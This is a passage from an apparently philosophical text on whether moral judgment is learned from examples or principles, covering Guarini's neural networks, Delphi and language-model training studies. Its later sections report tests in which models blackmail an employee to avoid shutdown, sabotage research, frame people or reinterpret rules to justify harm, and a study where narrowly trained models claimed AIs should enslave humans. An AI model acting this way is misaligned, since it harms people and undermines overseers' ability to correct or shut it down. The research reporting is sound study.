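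A child might also learn a rule's limits from examples, without being taught them or born with them. Shaun Nichols and colleagues defend this view in *Rational Learners and Moral Rules* (2016). They apply the "size principle" from research on how children learn words, which favours the narrowest hypothesis that fits the examples. Suppose a new pupil sees four children told off for leaving their bags in a corridor. The rule might forbid only leaving a bag there, or it might also forbid walking past a bag that somebody else has left. Suppose too that there are ten ways to break the narrow rule and the wide rule adds ten more, all equally common. Under the wide rule, each child told off would be as likely to have walked past a bag as to have left one, so the chance that all four had left bags would be 1 in 16, whereas under the narrow rule it would be certain. If the pupil first thought the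 two rules equally likely, she should now be about 94% confident of the narrow one.

Nichols and his colleagues studied how adults learn invented rules from examples. When all the examples were of people doing something, the adults tended to conclude that the rule did not cover people who merely allowed it to happen. When the examples included someone who allowed it, they applied the rule more widely.

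This could explain the action principle without an innate moral grammar. If parents mostly scold children for what they do, children will conclude that the rules are mainly about actions. But the inference is sound only if the examples are a fair sample of the ways to break the rule. A teacher may scold the children who leave bags only because they are easier to catch. It is also less clear how children would learn the intention principle through the size principle, since parents seldom say whether a harm was a means or a side effect.

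Although this account removes much of the need for innate principles, it supports epistemic generalists more than particularists, because the learner acquires a rule. Particularists can reply that people who have a rule still need moral judgment to apply it. *Moral Appraisals Guide Intuitive Legal Determinations*, by Flanagan, de Almeida and colleagues, reports six studies, with 2,541 participants, of cases in which a rule's wording conflicts with deeper values. Participants' views of the rule's value and of the possible rule-breaker's character affected whether they thought the rule applied, sometimes against its literal meaning.

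Hauser, Young and Cushman acknowledge another difference between morality and grammar. Once researchers have identified a moral principle, people can consciously use it to decide what to do, whereas even distinguished linguists do not consult the abstract principles they discover when they talk. Someone who learns about double effect may start to apply it, or may decide it is a prejudice and try to ignore it.

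### Why agreement is not knowledge

These experiments cannot show that a verdict is knowledge, because they don't test whether it is true. When 89% of people say that Denise may turn the train, we learn only what they think. A utilitarian will say that Frank should shove the man, and that the 89% who disagree are mistaken. People may be tacitly guided by the principle of double effect even if it is false, but in that case they cannot know it. Researchers would need moral argument, rather than a count of verdicts, to establish that the principle is true.

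Sinhababu uses experimental results to argue against double effect, as Greene and the philosopher Peter Singer had hoped to do. Such an argument also needs a moral premise, for example that physical contact makes no difference to whether killing someone is wrong. The experiments can show that contact affects people's verdicts, but not that it shouldn't.

Many participants in the 2006 study seem to have accepted that premise. Some realized that contact had influenced them and then called it morally irrelevant. Yet its influence was strong. In the boxcar stories, the study's version of the footbridge case, participants rated pushing the man by hand 1.07 points worse than pulling a lever that dropped him in front of the boxcar. They rated dropping him as a means only 0.50 points worse than dropping him as a side effect. So a person who condemns Frank may be responding more to the push than to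 his using the man to stop the train. If she would have excused him for pulling a lever, and contact really is irrelevant, she does not know that he acted wrongly, even if he did.

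## Small neural networks trained on moral cases

An artificial neural network, a program loosely modelled on brain cells, is easier to inspect than a human brain. Its designer chooses every example it learns from and can look up every number inside it, while psychologists cannot read the connections in a participant's brain to find out what produced her verdict. Some particularists have hoped that such networks would show how a learner could tell right from wrong without principles, and the philosopher Marcello Guarini built several to test this.

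### Learning without stated rules

A neural network consists of simple units joined by connections. Each unit holds a number, and each connection has a weight, which determines how strongly one unit affects the next. To train a network, a programmer feeds in an example and compares the network's output with the right answer. A standard rule, which has no moral content, then adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce the error. After many rounds the network may sort the examples correctly, and often new ones too, although nobody has written a rule for sorting them.

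Churchland, in *Rules*, describes a network that reads emotions from faces. An image on 4,096 input units passes through 327,680 connections to a layer of 80 units, then to five output units, one for each emotion. Training makes the network respond mainly to the mouth and eyebrows. Churchland thinks moral perception works in much the same way. A schoolchild who sees Johnny slip a banana out of the lunch bag next to Michael fits the scene to a prototype of theft, formed from earlier cases, and protests within a second. She may be wrong, since Michael may have stolen the banana from Johnny first. On this view, moral education consists of adjusting connections in the brain.

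Churchland also argues that people can do without rules. A stroke destroyed his relative Betty's ability to use or understand language, but she still comforted crying children and shared out pastries fairly. This is good evidence that people can judge well without putting rules into words, even silently. It is weaker evidence against tacit principles, because these need not take the form of sentences and Betty had grown up with language. Andy Clark shares Churchland's picture of the brain but thinks moral principles have a public role. He writes in *Making Moral Space* that their disagreement has something to do with the role of moral talk.

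Dancy appealed to neural networks only to defend his view of how people learn moral concepts. Guarini divides Dancy's suggestion into two claims. The first is that a network might extend what it has learned to new moral cases, and the second is that it might do so without general principles of any kind, including contributory ones. The first claim is easy to test, but the second depends on how we describe what is inside the network.

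### Jack and Jill

Guarini explains in *Computational Neural Modeling and the Philosophy of Ethics* (2011) that he wanted to understand human moral reasoning, not to build a machine that people could use. Wallach's *Artificial Moral Agents (AMAs)* (2007) describes an early experiment in which Guarini trained a network on 22 short cases and tested it on 38 more, which it was "relatively good" at classifying. But the network could become biased against one sex unless Jack and Jill did exactly the same things in the training cases.

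Guarini (2006) concluded in *Particularism and the Classification and Reclassification of Moral Cases* that a network might classify cases without principles but that reclassifying them was more of a problem. People reclassify a case when they reconsider an earlier verdict and change it.

His later network has eight input units, 24 hidden units between input and output, and one output unit. It receives a case one phrase at a time. After each phrase, 24 context units copy the numbers in the hidden units and feed them back in with the next phrase, which gives the network a short-term memory. In every case either Jack or Jill kills the other or allows the other to die. Most cases also include one or more of six motives and eight consequences. These are typical:

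| Case | Verdict Guarini assigned |
|---|---|
| Jill kills Jack to make money. | impermissible |
| Jack allows Jill to die out of revenge. | impermissible |
| Jill kills Jack in self-defence and to defend the innocent, and many innocent lives are saved. | permissible |
| Jack allows Jill to die, which frees him from an imposed burden. | permissible |
| Jack kills Jill, which frees him from an imposed burden. | impermissible |

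The last two rows represent the view that you may disconnect yourself from Thomson's violinist but that a woman may not have an abortion after rape. Guarini trained the network on 59 cases, including four like each of these two, and tested it on 267 others, including 33 more of each kind. The network classified all 66 as that view requires. Dancy's first claim therefore seems correct, at least for cases this simple.

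The network learned far better when Guarini supplied verdicts during a case as well as at the end. Some networks learned the cases only when he did this. The driver's story similarly has a new verdict at each stage. Intermediate verdicts make learning easier because, if the verdict changes when a phrase is added, the learner can tell which phrase made the difference.

### Case C

Once the network has received a whole case, its 24 hidden units hold 24 numbers. These can serve as the coordinates of a point in a 24-dimensional space, where similar cases are close together. The network developed this arrangement as it learned to classify the cases, without Guarini specifying which ones were similar.

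He then looked for the directions in which the points were most spread out. The most important one separated all the impermissible cases from the permissible ones. Killing, revenge and the suffering of many innocent people generally moved a case further towards the impermissible side. Self-defence, the relief of extreme suffering and freedom from an imposed burden moved it the other way.

In *Case Classification, Similarities, Spaces of Reasons, and Coherences*, Guarini (2013) discusses a case, C, in which Jill kills Jack to free herself from an imposed burden, sparing herself nine months in bed and an invasion of her privacy. Jack stands for the foetus in a very difficult pregnancy that resulted from rape. Guarini had trained the network to classify C as impermissible, and it did. But by the measure he used, C was closer to the permissible cases than to the other impermissible ones.

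The measure, called Mahalanobis distance, accounts for how spread out each group is. Suppose one breed of dog averages 10 kg and typically varies by 1 kg, while another averages 20 kg and typically varies by 5 kg. A 14 kg dog is nearer to the first average in kilograms, but it is four typical variations from that average and only 1.2 from the second, so by this measure it is closer to the second breed.

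Guarini explains C by the network's two stages. The weights leading into the hidden units determine where a case is located, and a second set turns that location into a verdict. He suggests that killing counts against C and the three freedoms count in its favour at both stages, but with different strengths at each. To use invented numbers, killing might count 3 against C at the first stage and each freedom 2 in favour, so the freedoms together outweigh killing by 6 to 3. If killing counts 8 at the second stage and the freedoms stay the same, killing outweighs them by 8 to 6.

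Guarini thinks something like this may happen in people. Someone who condemns abortion after rape may notice how much it resembles the violinist case, because her sense of similarity already conflicted with her verdict, and she may then change the verdict. The network cannot revise its verdict this way, because nothing in it compares the verdict on C with C's location. Guarini imagines a second, more reflective process that could.

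C's location is not very strong evidence, since it depends on how similarity is measured. If the permissible cases are more scattered, an unusual case may count as close to them for that reason alone. Guarini accepts that another measure might give a different result, but he thinks any account of similarity will need features that count one way or the other.

### Contributory principles in the weights

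Guarini also tested features separately, which is more direct. When he entered "Jill kills Jack" with no motive or consequence, the network classified it as impermissible. He had never directly trained it on that case, although the verdicts on unfinished cases may have trained it indirectly. He then replaced "kills" with a meaningless input that the network had never received, and added freedom from an imposed burden as the consequence. The network classified this case as permissible.

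He concludes that contributory principles are implicit in the weights. Each principle specifies whether a feature counts for or against an action, but not how much, so other features can strengthen or weaken that feature's effect.

A holist could object that killing and freedom are separate reasons when they occur apart but form a single, indivisible reason when they occur together. Guarini replies that this would leave C's location unexplained, since C seems to be close to the permissible cases because of the freedoms in it. He also argues that if features had no tendency to count one way rather than the other, a learner would have no basis for judging a new combination.

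Dancy's own holism is milder. He allows that a feature can have a default direction, which other features may reverse or cancel, and he thinks we need an explanation only when a feature departs from its default. Guarini tests this with a story about people trapped in a cave because a large man is stuck in the only exit. In one version they can get out only by killing him, in another only by gravely wounding him, and in a third simply by asking him to make an effort. The first version is morally more like the second than like the third. Guarini thinks this is because killing still counts against the act, even if saving everyone outweighs it.

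Dancy can agree that the killing still counts against the act. Guarini objects that people who think saving so many lives cancels the reason against killing want to know why that reason still counts, even though it counts by default. This is a fair criticism of Dancy's test for defaults, but it does not show that defaults never reverse.

### What the training cases leave open

A better reply for holists is that if Guarini assigned verdicts as though killing always counts against an act, a network that reproduces those verdicts will probably treat killing that way too, whether or not that is correct. The contributory principles he found may reflect his verdicts more than what moral learning requires.

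An older experiment in law shows how much a network's learning depends on its training examples. In *Neural Networks and Open Texture*, Bench-Capon (1993) invented a benefit with six conditions for pensioners who visit a spouse in hospital. One condition concerned the applicant's age and sex. Another required the hospital to be nearby for inpatients but far away for outpatients. He trained three networks on 2,400 applications, and all three classified about 99% of 2,000 new ones correctly, even though none of them used distance and two did not use age either.

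The networks could do so well because most ineligible applications failed several conditions. Bench-Capon designed 400 applications in a set of 2,400 to fail one of the two neglected conditions. Each of these had an even chance of failing each of the other four conditions as well, so only about one in 16, or 25 applications, would pass all four and be wrongly accepted by a network that checked only those four. When he tested the networks on applications that failed only one condition, their accuracy fell to between 72% and 77%.

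He then trained new networks on applications of that kind. Two of the three learned the task, getting about 98% of such applications right. The one whose workings he describes had also roughly learned the condition about distance, so that being near the hospital counted for some applicants and against others. A network can therefore learn a feature that counts in opposite directions in different cases, as holists think moral features can, if its training examples show this.

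Bench-Capon discovered what the first networks had missed only because he had written the conditions himself. Nobody has a complete list of the conditions that make acts wrong. So a network that agreed with a wise person about thousands of acts might still be ignoring something she thought important, and we might not know which cases would reveal this.

### Whether the network grasps a principle

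Even if Guarini has described his network correctly, particularists can say that he, not the network, grasps the principles. The network contains weights, and an observer can summarize their effects by saying that killing counts against an act. As with Quine's schoolboys, that rule can fit the network's behavior without guiding it.

*Using Machine Learning to Guide Cognitive Modeling* (2019) shows how much of a network's behaviour such a summary can capture. A neural network predicted people's answers to moral dilemmas better than a simpler, interpretable model. The researchers looked at the dilemmas where the network did better, identified six features that the simpler model lacked, and added them to it as principles. The simpler model then reached 77.1% accuracy, almost as good as the network. But the two models may still reach similar predictions in different ways.

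Guarini has more evidence than a match between the network's verdicts and a principle, because he examined the hidden units and changed the inputs one at a time. By Evans's criterion, though, the network would tacitly know a principle about killing only if a distinct state in it explained its verdicts on killing. The network represents 18 phrases with only eight input units, so phrases have to share units, and changing the weights from one unit may affect several phrases. The network may still embody the principle in a more scattered way, as Crispin Wright allowed that a pigeon's brain might embody a navigation program. Particularists can reasonably answer that "embodying a principle" then means little more than being reliably sensitive to killing, which they never denied.

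The order in which facts are presented may also affect a network's verdict. Guarini and Benko (2016), in *Order Effects, Moral Cognition, and Intelligence*, compared two networks that classify moral situations, only one of which was sensitive to order. The principle that killing counts against an act gives no reason to judge the act differently when the killing is mentioned last, so if a network's verdict changes, it depends on something besides the principle. Despite this defect, the order-sensitive network had advantages in learning and coped better with noise.

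### What the designer supplied

Guarini calls his network "toy-like". With 57 units, it is far too simple to be a realistic model of a brain. According to *Artificial virtuous agents in a multiagent tragedy of the commons* (2022), Howard and Muntean proposed a more ambitious successor that would evolve populations of networks, but left out crucial details and reported only fragmentary results.

Guarini also did much of the moral work before training began, by choosing which motives and consequences to include. Phrases such as "self-defence" and "imposed burden" already pick out what matters, so the network never had to detect that a burden was imposed or filter out irrelevant details such as the colour of Jack's shoelaces. Bench-Capon's networks coped with 52 irrelevant inputs, but they had 2,400 examples to learn from. Guarini points out that rape and slavery both violate a person's autonomy,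 and that a network would fail to detect this similarity if the descriptions did not mention autonomy. He suggests that another system could add such information, but that system would need much of the sensitivity that particularists are trying to explain.

Guarini also chose the verdicts, and he takes no position on whether they are true. He could instead have trained a network on cases that labelled killing to escape an imposed burden as permissible. Success on new cases would show that the network had learned his labels. That success would amount to knowing that an act was wrong only if matching reliable labels were enough for knowledge.

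The network also cannot give reasons. If someone asks why C is impermissible, Guarini has to answer. This does not prove that the network lacks tacit principles, since people often cannot explain their verdicts either. But people can usually learn from reasons others offer, while this network learns only from verdicts.

*Acting for the Right Reasons* (2024) describes a different kind of learner, which also receives reasons. When the learner does something impermissible, a "moral judge" tells it which obligation it should have fulfilled and why. For example, if it stands idle while someone is drowning, the judge reports that it should have attempted a rescue because a person was drowning. This teaches the learner which feature mattered, not just that it acted wrongly. However, when the judge is a program, it derives these obligations from rules that somebody wrote in advance.

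## Language models taught by examples and by written principles

Guarini chose in advance which features of an act his network could represent. A language model, a much larger neural network trained to predict text, takes ordinary sentences as input, so any fact that someone can put into words may affect its verdict. Researchers have trained language models on moral verdicts, on written principles and on both, and then tested them on new cases. Success on these tests cannot show that a learner can do without principles, because the books and websites used to train the models before their moral training contain many moral principles. But researchers can train copies of one model in different ways and compare the results, which they cannot do with a child.

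### Delphi

Delphi, which Jiang, Hwang and colleagues presented in *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021), was an early large-scale attempt. A user types in a situation, and Delphi returns a short verdict such as "it's rude". Its designers started with a version of Google's language model T5 that had been trained to answer common-sense questions, because judging whether a child may touch an electric socket with a coin takes some knowledge of electricity. They then trained it on 1.7 million moral judgments, mostly by educated white Americans paid to do such work online.

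Delphi's verdicts changed with context, as people's do in the driver's case. It classified killing a bear as wrong, killing a bear to save a child as okay, and killing a bear to please a child as wrong. For situations that were not in its training data, its verdicts matched human judgments 92.8% of the time, compared with 60.2% for GPT-3, a general-purpose model from OpenAI.

Delphi learned from principles as well as cases, although its designers describe its training as learning from examples instead of rules. *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) explains that about 478,000 of the training items came from rules of thumb, such as "it is kind to protect the feelings of others". Delphi had to accept these and reject their opposites, and many of them are hedged principles. With only 0.1% of the training examples, fewer than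 2,000, Delphi reached 86.9% accuracy. A learner starting from nothing could hardly do that, so Delphi was probably drawing on what T5 had already learned from text.

Delphi's failures became obvious once the public could use it. Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality* reports that Delphi rated spending $15 million on Christmas presents for one's own children as okay, but $15 billion as wasteful. Users also easily got racist, sexist and pro-genocidal answers, and within days the website carried a disclaimer. Discover's *Ethical AI Matches Human Judgements in 90 per cent of Moral Dilemmas* describes Delphi's trouble with lawbreaking, such as running a red light, which an emergency might excuse but being in a hurry never does.

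To measure Delphi's prejudices, its designers combined 38 human rights with 213 groups of people, producing statements such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi rejected 1.3% of the statements overall, and about 6% of those about groups defined by wealth or class. When the designers changed "have the right" to "should have the right", it rejected only 0.2%. Some of the original errors may therefore have been about the rights people enjoy in practice rather than those they are owed.

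Jiang and colleagues concluded that a system needs both examples and principles. They built a hybrid that collects Delphi's verdicts on a situation, on its parts and on paraphrases of it. The hybrid also applies ten rules from the philosopher Bernard Gert, such as "do not kill", and looks for the answer that leaves the fewest contradictions. Accuracy rose by 3.7% on morally charged queries that users had written to make Delphi fail, but fell by 2.0% on ordinary situations. These results roughly fit the idea that crude rules help most where examples are scarce, although using the verdicts on parts and paraphrases may have produced some of the gain.

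General-purpose models have improved since GPT-3 without any such moral textbook. GPT-4 matched 79.5% of the judgments in Delphi's test, still well below Delphi's own score. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues, 2026) tested three leading models from 2025 on 500 cases, selected to exclude any that a model could solve without moral thought. Each model matched the majority of three human annotators in 88% or 89% of cases. The annotators agreed with one another about 88% of the time, so a much higher score would mean little.

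### Right actions with and without reasons

To find out what principles add, researchers have to vary the training. In *Diagnosing Moral Reasoning Acquisition in Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained small models on 10,000 situations. Some versions gave a verdict directly, some first named a moral foundation (a broad category such as fairness), and some first stated a rule of thumb. They scored one of the models, Mistral, by how many words its verdicts shared with the human ones. Naming the foundation raised its score from 0.23 to 0.46 on one collection of situations and from 0.07 to 0.31 on another. Stating a rule of thumb helped just as much on the first collection but slightly lowered the score on the second.

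Shared words are a crude measure of similarity, and the test situations came from the same collections as the training ones. Liu and colleagues argue that the models succeeded mainly where a test situation resembled something in the training set. Morally similar situations often share little wording. For example, the annotators put "Kicking a kid out of his birthday party" and "Not telling my mom I smoke weed" in the same moral category.

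*MoralReason* (2025) describes training models on dilemmas paired with utilitarian, deontological or virtue-based reasoning. On new dilemmas, the models' scores for following the intended framework rose by 0.757 for utilitarianism and 0.450 for deontology. So a model can learn to extend a moral theory to new cases, but the result does not show whether training on verdicts alone would have worked as well.

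The company Anthropic made a more direct comparison with its model Claude. In its tests, the model works on its own as an agent and can protect itself or its goals by doing something wrong. In one, it learns from company emails that an employee is about to shut it down and is having an affair, so it could blackmail him. The others offer it a chance to sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, report how often Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved after different kinds of training:

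| Additional training | Average rate of misconduct |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| About 10,000 examples of an AI acting rightly in similar situations | 15% |
| Similar examples in which the AI also reasons about its ethics and values | about 3% |
| A much smaller set in which the AI advises people about their own ethical dilemmas | about 1% |

The second and third rows are the most informative because the AI acts rightly in both sets of examples. The reasons it gave mattered more than what it did. The last row shows that the lesson can carry over to unfamiliar situations, since giving advice in a conversation is very different from acting alone with access to a company's email.

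But the examples differed in more than whether they contained reasons. The researchers generated the ones with reasons by telling a model to value things like honesty and openness, and they removed this instruction before training. A model rewrote each answer in the advice data to fit Anthropic's constitution, a document describing the character and conduct the company wants Claude to have. Without the rewriting, the rate of misconduct was 19%. The rewritten answers may simply have been better in several ways.

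Particularists can also point out that reasons need not be principles. An AI that explains why using this man's affair against him would be a betrayal gives a reason about one case. McDowell's teacher does much the same when he shows a pupil what to do and says a little about why. So the experiment is good evidence that models learn more from verdicts with reasons than from verdicts alone, but weaker evidence that the reasons have to be general.

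In another experiment, the researchers taught the constitution more directly, through documents about it and stories about AIs behaving admirably. This reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not specifically about blackmail. The training combined general statements with particular cases, and Kutasov and colleagues think teaching principles and demonstrating good behaviour work best together.

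### The same examples under different principles

The pupil who was adding 2 had seen only numbers that fitted infinitely many rules. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) created a similar situation in *Model Spec Midtraining*. They trained two copies of a small language model on identical conversations in which an assistant preferred some cheeses to others, such as cream cheese to Brie. Before that, they had trained one copy on documents that explained these preferences by the value of affordability, and the other on documents that explained them by a love of American culture. Afterward, the first copy preferred cheaper art, clothes and transport, and the second took more pro-American positions on politics.

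The documents acted as an inductive bias, leading each copy to favour one of the patterns that fitted its examples. This supports the generalist's claim that already accepting a principle changes what a learner takes from the same cases. It does not show that every learner needs a principle, because an inductive bias can also come from how a learner is built or from earlier cases.

The researchers then used the method to discourage misconduct and compared it with part of an approach called deliberative alignment. In *Deliberative Alignment* (2024), Guan and colleagues at OpenAI teach a model a written safety specification. The model first answers requests with the relevant rules in view, reasoning about how they apply. OpenAI then trains it on those answers without showing it the rules, so it has to learn to recall them. Finally, a second model that can see the rules rewards answers that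 comply with them.

Li and colleagues adapted only the stage that trains on reasoned answers. They tested two models called Qwen on situations like Anthropic's blackmail test:

| Training | Misconduct, Qwen2.5-32B | Misconduct, Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| None of the training under test | 68% | 54% |
| Examples with reasoning, adapted from deliberative alignment | 48% | 14% |
| Documents explaining the principles, followed by examples | 5% | 7% |

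When the researchers increased the number of examples with reasoning to as many as 80,000, Qwen3 did about as well without the documents as with them. With the documents, it needed only about a tenth as many of these examples to do equally well. This faster learning from principles matters for moral upbringing, since children see far fewer than 80,000 worked examples of good conduct.

### Rules or judgment

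Developers disagree about what such documents should contain. OpenAI's specification for its models relies more on explicit rules, while Anthropic's constitution relies more on values and judgment. The version of the constitution published in January 2026 acknowledges that rules are more predictable and make compliance easier to check. It keeps a few absolute prohibitions, such as one on helping people make biological weapons. Elsewhere it generally favors judgment, on the grounds that rules do not cover every situation and can do harm when followed rigidly.

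This is close to McDowell's view that any moral code will sometimes give the wrong answer if applied mechanically. But the constitution is a written document with many general statements about honesty, harm and respect, so it is evidence only against relying on exceptionless principles, not against giving a learner principles.

Li and colleagues tested the disagreement by writing three documents based on the same five rules. The first contained only the rules, the second also explained the values behind them, and the third, which was as long as the second, divided them into many more detailed rules. Both longer documents reduced misconduct, but the explanations were better at preventing models from reinterpreting their rules to justify something harmful. Qwen2.5 did this 20% of the time with the bare rules, 12% with the detailed rules and 2% with the explanations. For Qwen3, the figures were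 6%, 2% and 0%.

This result is compatible with generalism. A moral principle is supposed to explain why acts are right or wrong, so on the generalist's view, someone who learns only that a rule exists has not learned everything she needs. The result does count against the idea that adding more conditions to a rule is always the best remedy when people misapply it.

### A broad lesson that nobody stated

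Narrow examples can also teach a model much broader behavior. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with a program and the assistant supplies code with security flaws without mentioning them. The examples contained nothing about how to treat people in general. Yet about 20% of the trained model's answers to a selected set of unrelated questions were harmful, and some included the claim that AIs should enslave humans.

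The effect disappeared when the researchers changed the requests so that users asked for insecure code for a computer security class. The assistant in these examples wrote the same kind of code but deceived nobody, so the code alone did not cause the effect. The model seems to have picked up the character that the original examples suggested the assistant had, and then shown it elsewhere.

This resembles moral learning as particularists describe it, since the model extended a few thousand cases to very different ones without any stated rule. But the training may have activated general knowledge the model already had from reading many stories in which people who are malicious in one way are malicious in others. The model also learned the wrong lesson if the aim was only to make it write bad code.

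In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) report that models that had changed in this way had a pattern of internal activity associated with morally dubious characters in text. Strengthening this pattern made a model misbehave, and suppressing it made a misbehaving model behave better. A single state therefore affected answers on many subjects, which is part of what Evans's criterion for tacit knowledge requires. But the state seems more like a character trait than a principle. To credit the model with a principle, we would also want to see it revise the relevant answers together for a relevant reason.

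Anthropic's constitution cites a similar danger as a reason to limit its use of rules. Suppose a company trains a model to always recommend professional help when people discuss their feelings, even when this doesn't help them. The model might learn that it cares more about protecting itself than about the person it is talking to. If so, training a model to follow a rule can teach it something different from the rule.

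### Compressing many choices into a few principles

Researchers have also worked in the opposite direction, from human choices to principles that would reproduce them. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) starts with records of which of two chatbot answers people preferred. A language model proposes principles that could explain individual choices, such as "select the more polite output". The researchers merge principles that are nearly the same, test how well each one predicts the recorded choices, and keep the best. A language model then uses the finished list to predict choices.

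The method worked well on artificial choices that followed three simple principles, one of which was to prefer cats to dogs. Real choices are harder to summarize as principles. *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (Clifford, Amir and colleagues, 2026) reports that language models given lists of 30 principles predicted 64.5% of new choices correctly on average, when guessing would get 50% right.

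They also found that a list of principles does not determine which answer is better. Suppose the principles are to prefer answers that are accurate, short and polite. One answer is more accurate, and the other is shorter and more polite. The second wins if each principle has one vote, but the first wins if accuracy has priority. Given the same list and choices, a language model that combined the principles in its own way agreed with a majority vote only 73% of the time. Rewriting the weaker principles raised the agreement to 78%. Different models also disagreed about which answer a given principle favoured.

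Ross would have expected the low accuracy, since he thought that people can know which considerations count without having rules for weighing them. But it is not strong evidence that moral judgment can't be written down. People choose inconsistently and disagree with one another, so no list of principles could predict every choice. Many of the choices also had little to do with morality, and some of the principles that Findeis and colleagues found concerned length or the use of numbered lists.

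Findeis and colleagues point out that even if a list of principles fits people's choices, other lists may fit equally well, and none need be what the people had in mind. Quine made the same point about grammars that fit a speaker's sentences equally well.

### Moral reasoning as distinct from verdicts

A model may reach the same verdict as a person for different reasons. Chiu and colleagues' *MoReBench* (2025) tests reasoning and allows for more than one defensible conclusion. It contains 1,000 dilemmas and 23,018 criteria written by 53 experts in moral philosophy. A criterion might require an answer to identify everyone affected, or to explain how two considerations bear on each other. The criteria are weighted by importance, and another language model checks which ones an answer meets.

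To see whether the criteria favoured one side, the researchers had experts write good arguments for opposite conclusions about the same dilemmas. The two groups of arguments scored almost equally, at 0.53 and 0.55. Among the language models the researchers tested, neither size nor results in mathematics and science predicted how well a model would do.

Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, think the test underestimates the models, because a writer may be aware of a consideration and still leave it out of an essay. They therefore gave three leading models the philosophers' task of writing criteria for each dilemma. The models' criteria covered between 84% and 89% of what the philosophers had included, whereas the models' essays had scored between 68% and 72%. The models' criteria also included many relevant considerations that the philosophers had left out.

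This is good evidence that the models can recognise what matters in a dilemma, but weaker evidence that they reason well about it. Four much smaller models covered between 81% and 86% of the philosophers' criteria, nearly as many as a leading model, but their essays scored below 60%. Listing considerations is therefore probably easier than reasoning well about them. Zhu and Lazar distinguish knowing the considerations from organising them into a sound answer. Contributory principles may be enough for the first task, but someone who knows only what counts for and against an act still has to weigh those considerations.

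Machidon and colleagues compared the reasons people and models gave for their verdicts. In one case, a man is told he is supposed to pay cash at a toll booth and replies that he doesn't have to because he stole the car. All three annotators and all seven models rejected the excuse. Two of the annotators classified it as irrelevant to the duty to pay, while every model classified it as morally wrong. In cases about duties and excuses, people cited promise-keeping more than any other principle. The models cited it much less often and appealed more to harm, respect and justice.

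These differences are systematic, but people also differ from one another. On a scale where 1 means two judges cited exactly the same principles, the average overlap in cases about duties was 0.27 between two people and 0.24 between a person and a model. In everyday cases, the averages were 0.42 and 0.35. People who mostly agree about verdicts often cite different principles, as the members of the US commission on research ethics did. The reasons a model gives may not have produced its verdict, just as the reasons Haidt's participants gave for condemning the siblings may not have produced theirs.

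### Agreement and moral knowledge

Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers on language models' ethical competence and found that the evaluations focused mainly on whether models match human judgments. A model that matches those judgments perfectly will still be wrong whenever the people are wrong. Delphi, which learned mainly from Americans, classified eating with the left hand in India as normal, although many people there find it offensive.

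If the people are reliable, a model that has learned from them might be reliable too, and some philosophers would count its correct verdicts as knowledge. But matching verdicts on a fixed set of cases is not enough for knowledge. A person does not know that the driver acted wrongly if she would have excused him had his van been blue. Zhu and Lazar cite an experiment by Shaw and colleagues in which irrelevant emotional details shifted models' moral judgments by more than 30%, even in fairly clear cases. People have similar weaknesses, as the experiment with hypnosis and disgust showed, so a correct verdict from either a person or a model may be partly luck.

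Even if a model passed every such test, that would not show that cases alone are enough. To test that, researchers would have to remove general moral statements from all of the model's training text, including laws, sermons, proverbs and parents' explanations in novels. They would also have to decide what to do about words like "cruel" and "unfair", which may carry general moral lessons. If the model still learned to judge well, they could conclude that a learner does not have to be given principles, but they would still need to find out whether it had worked out some of its own.
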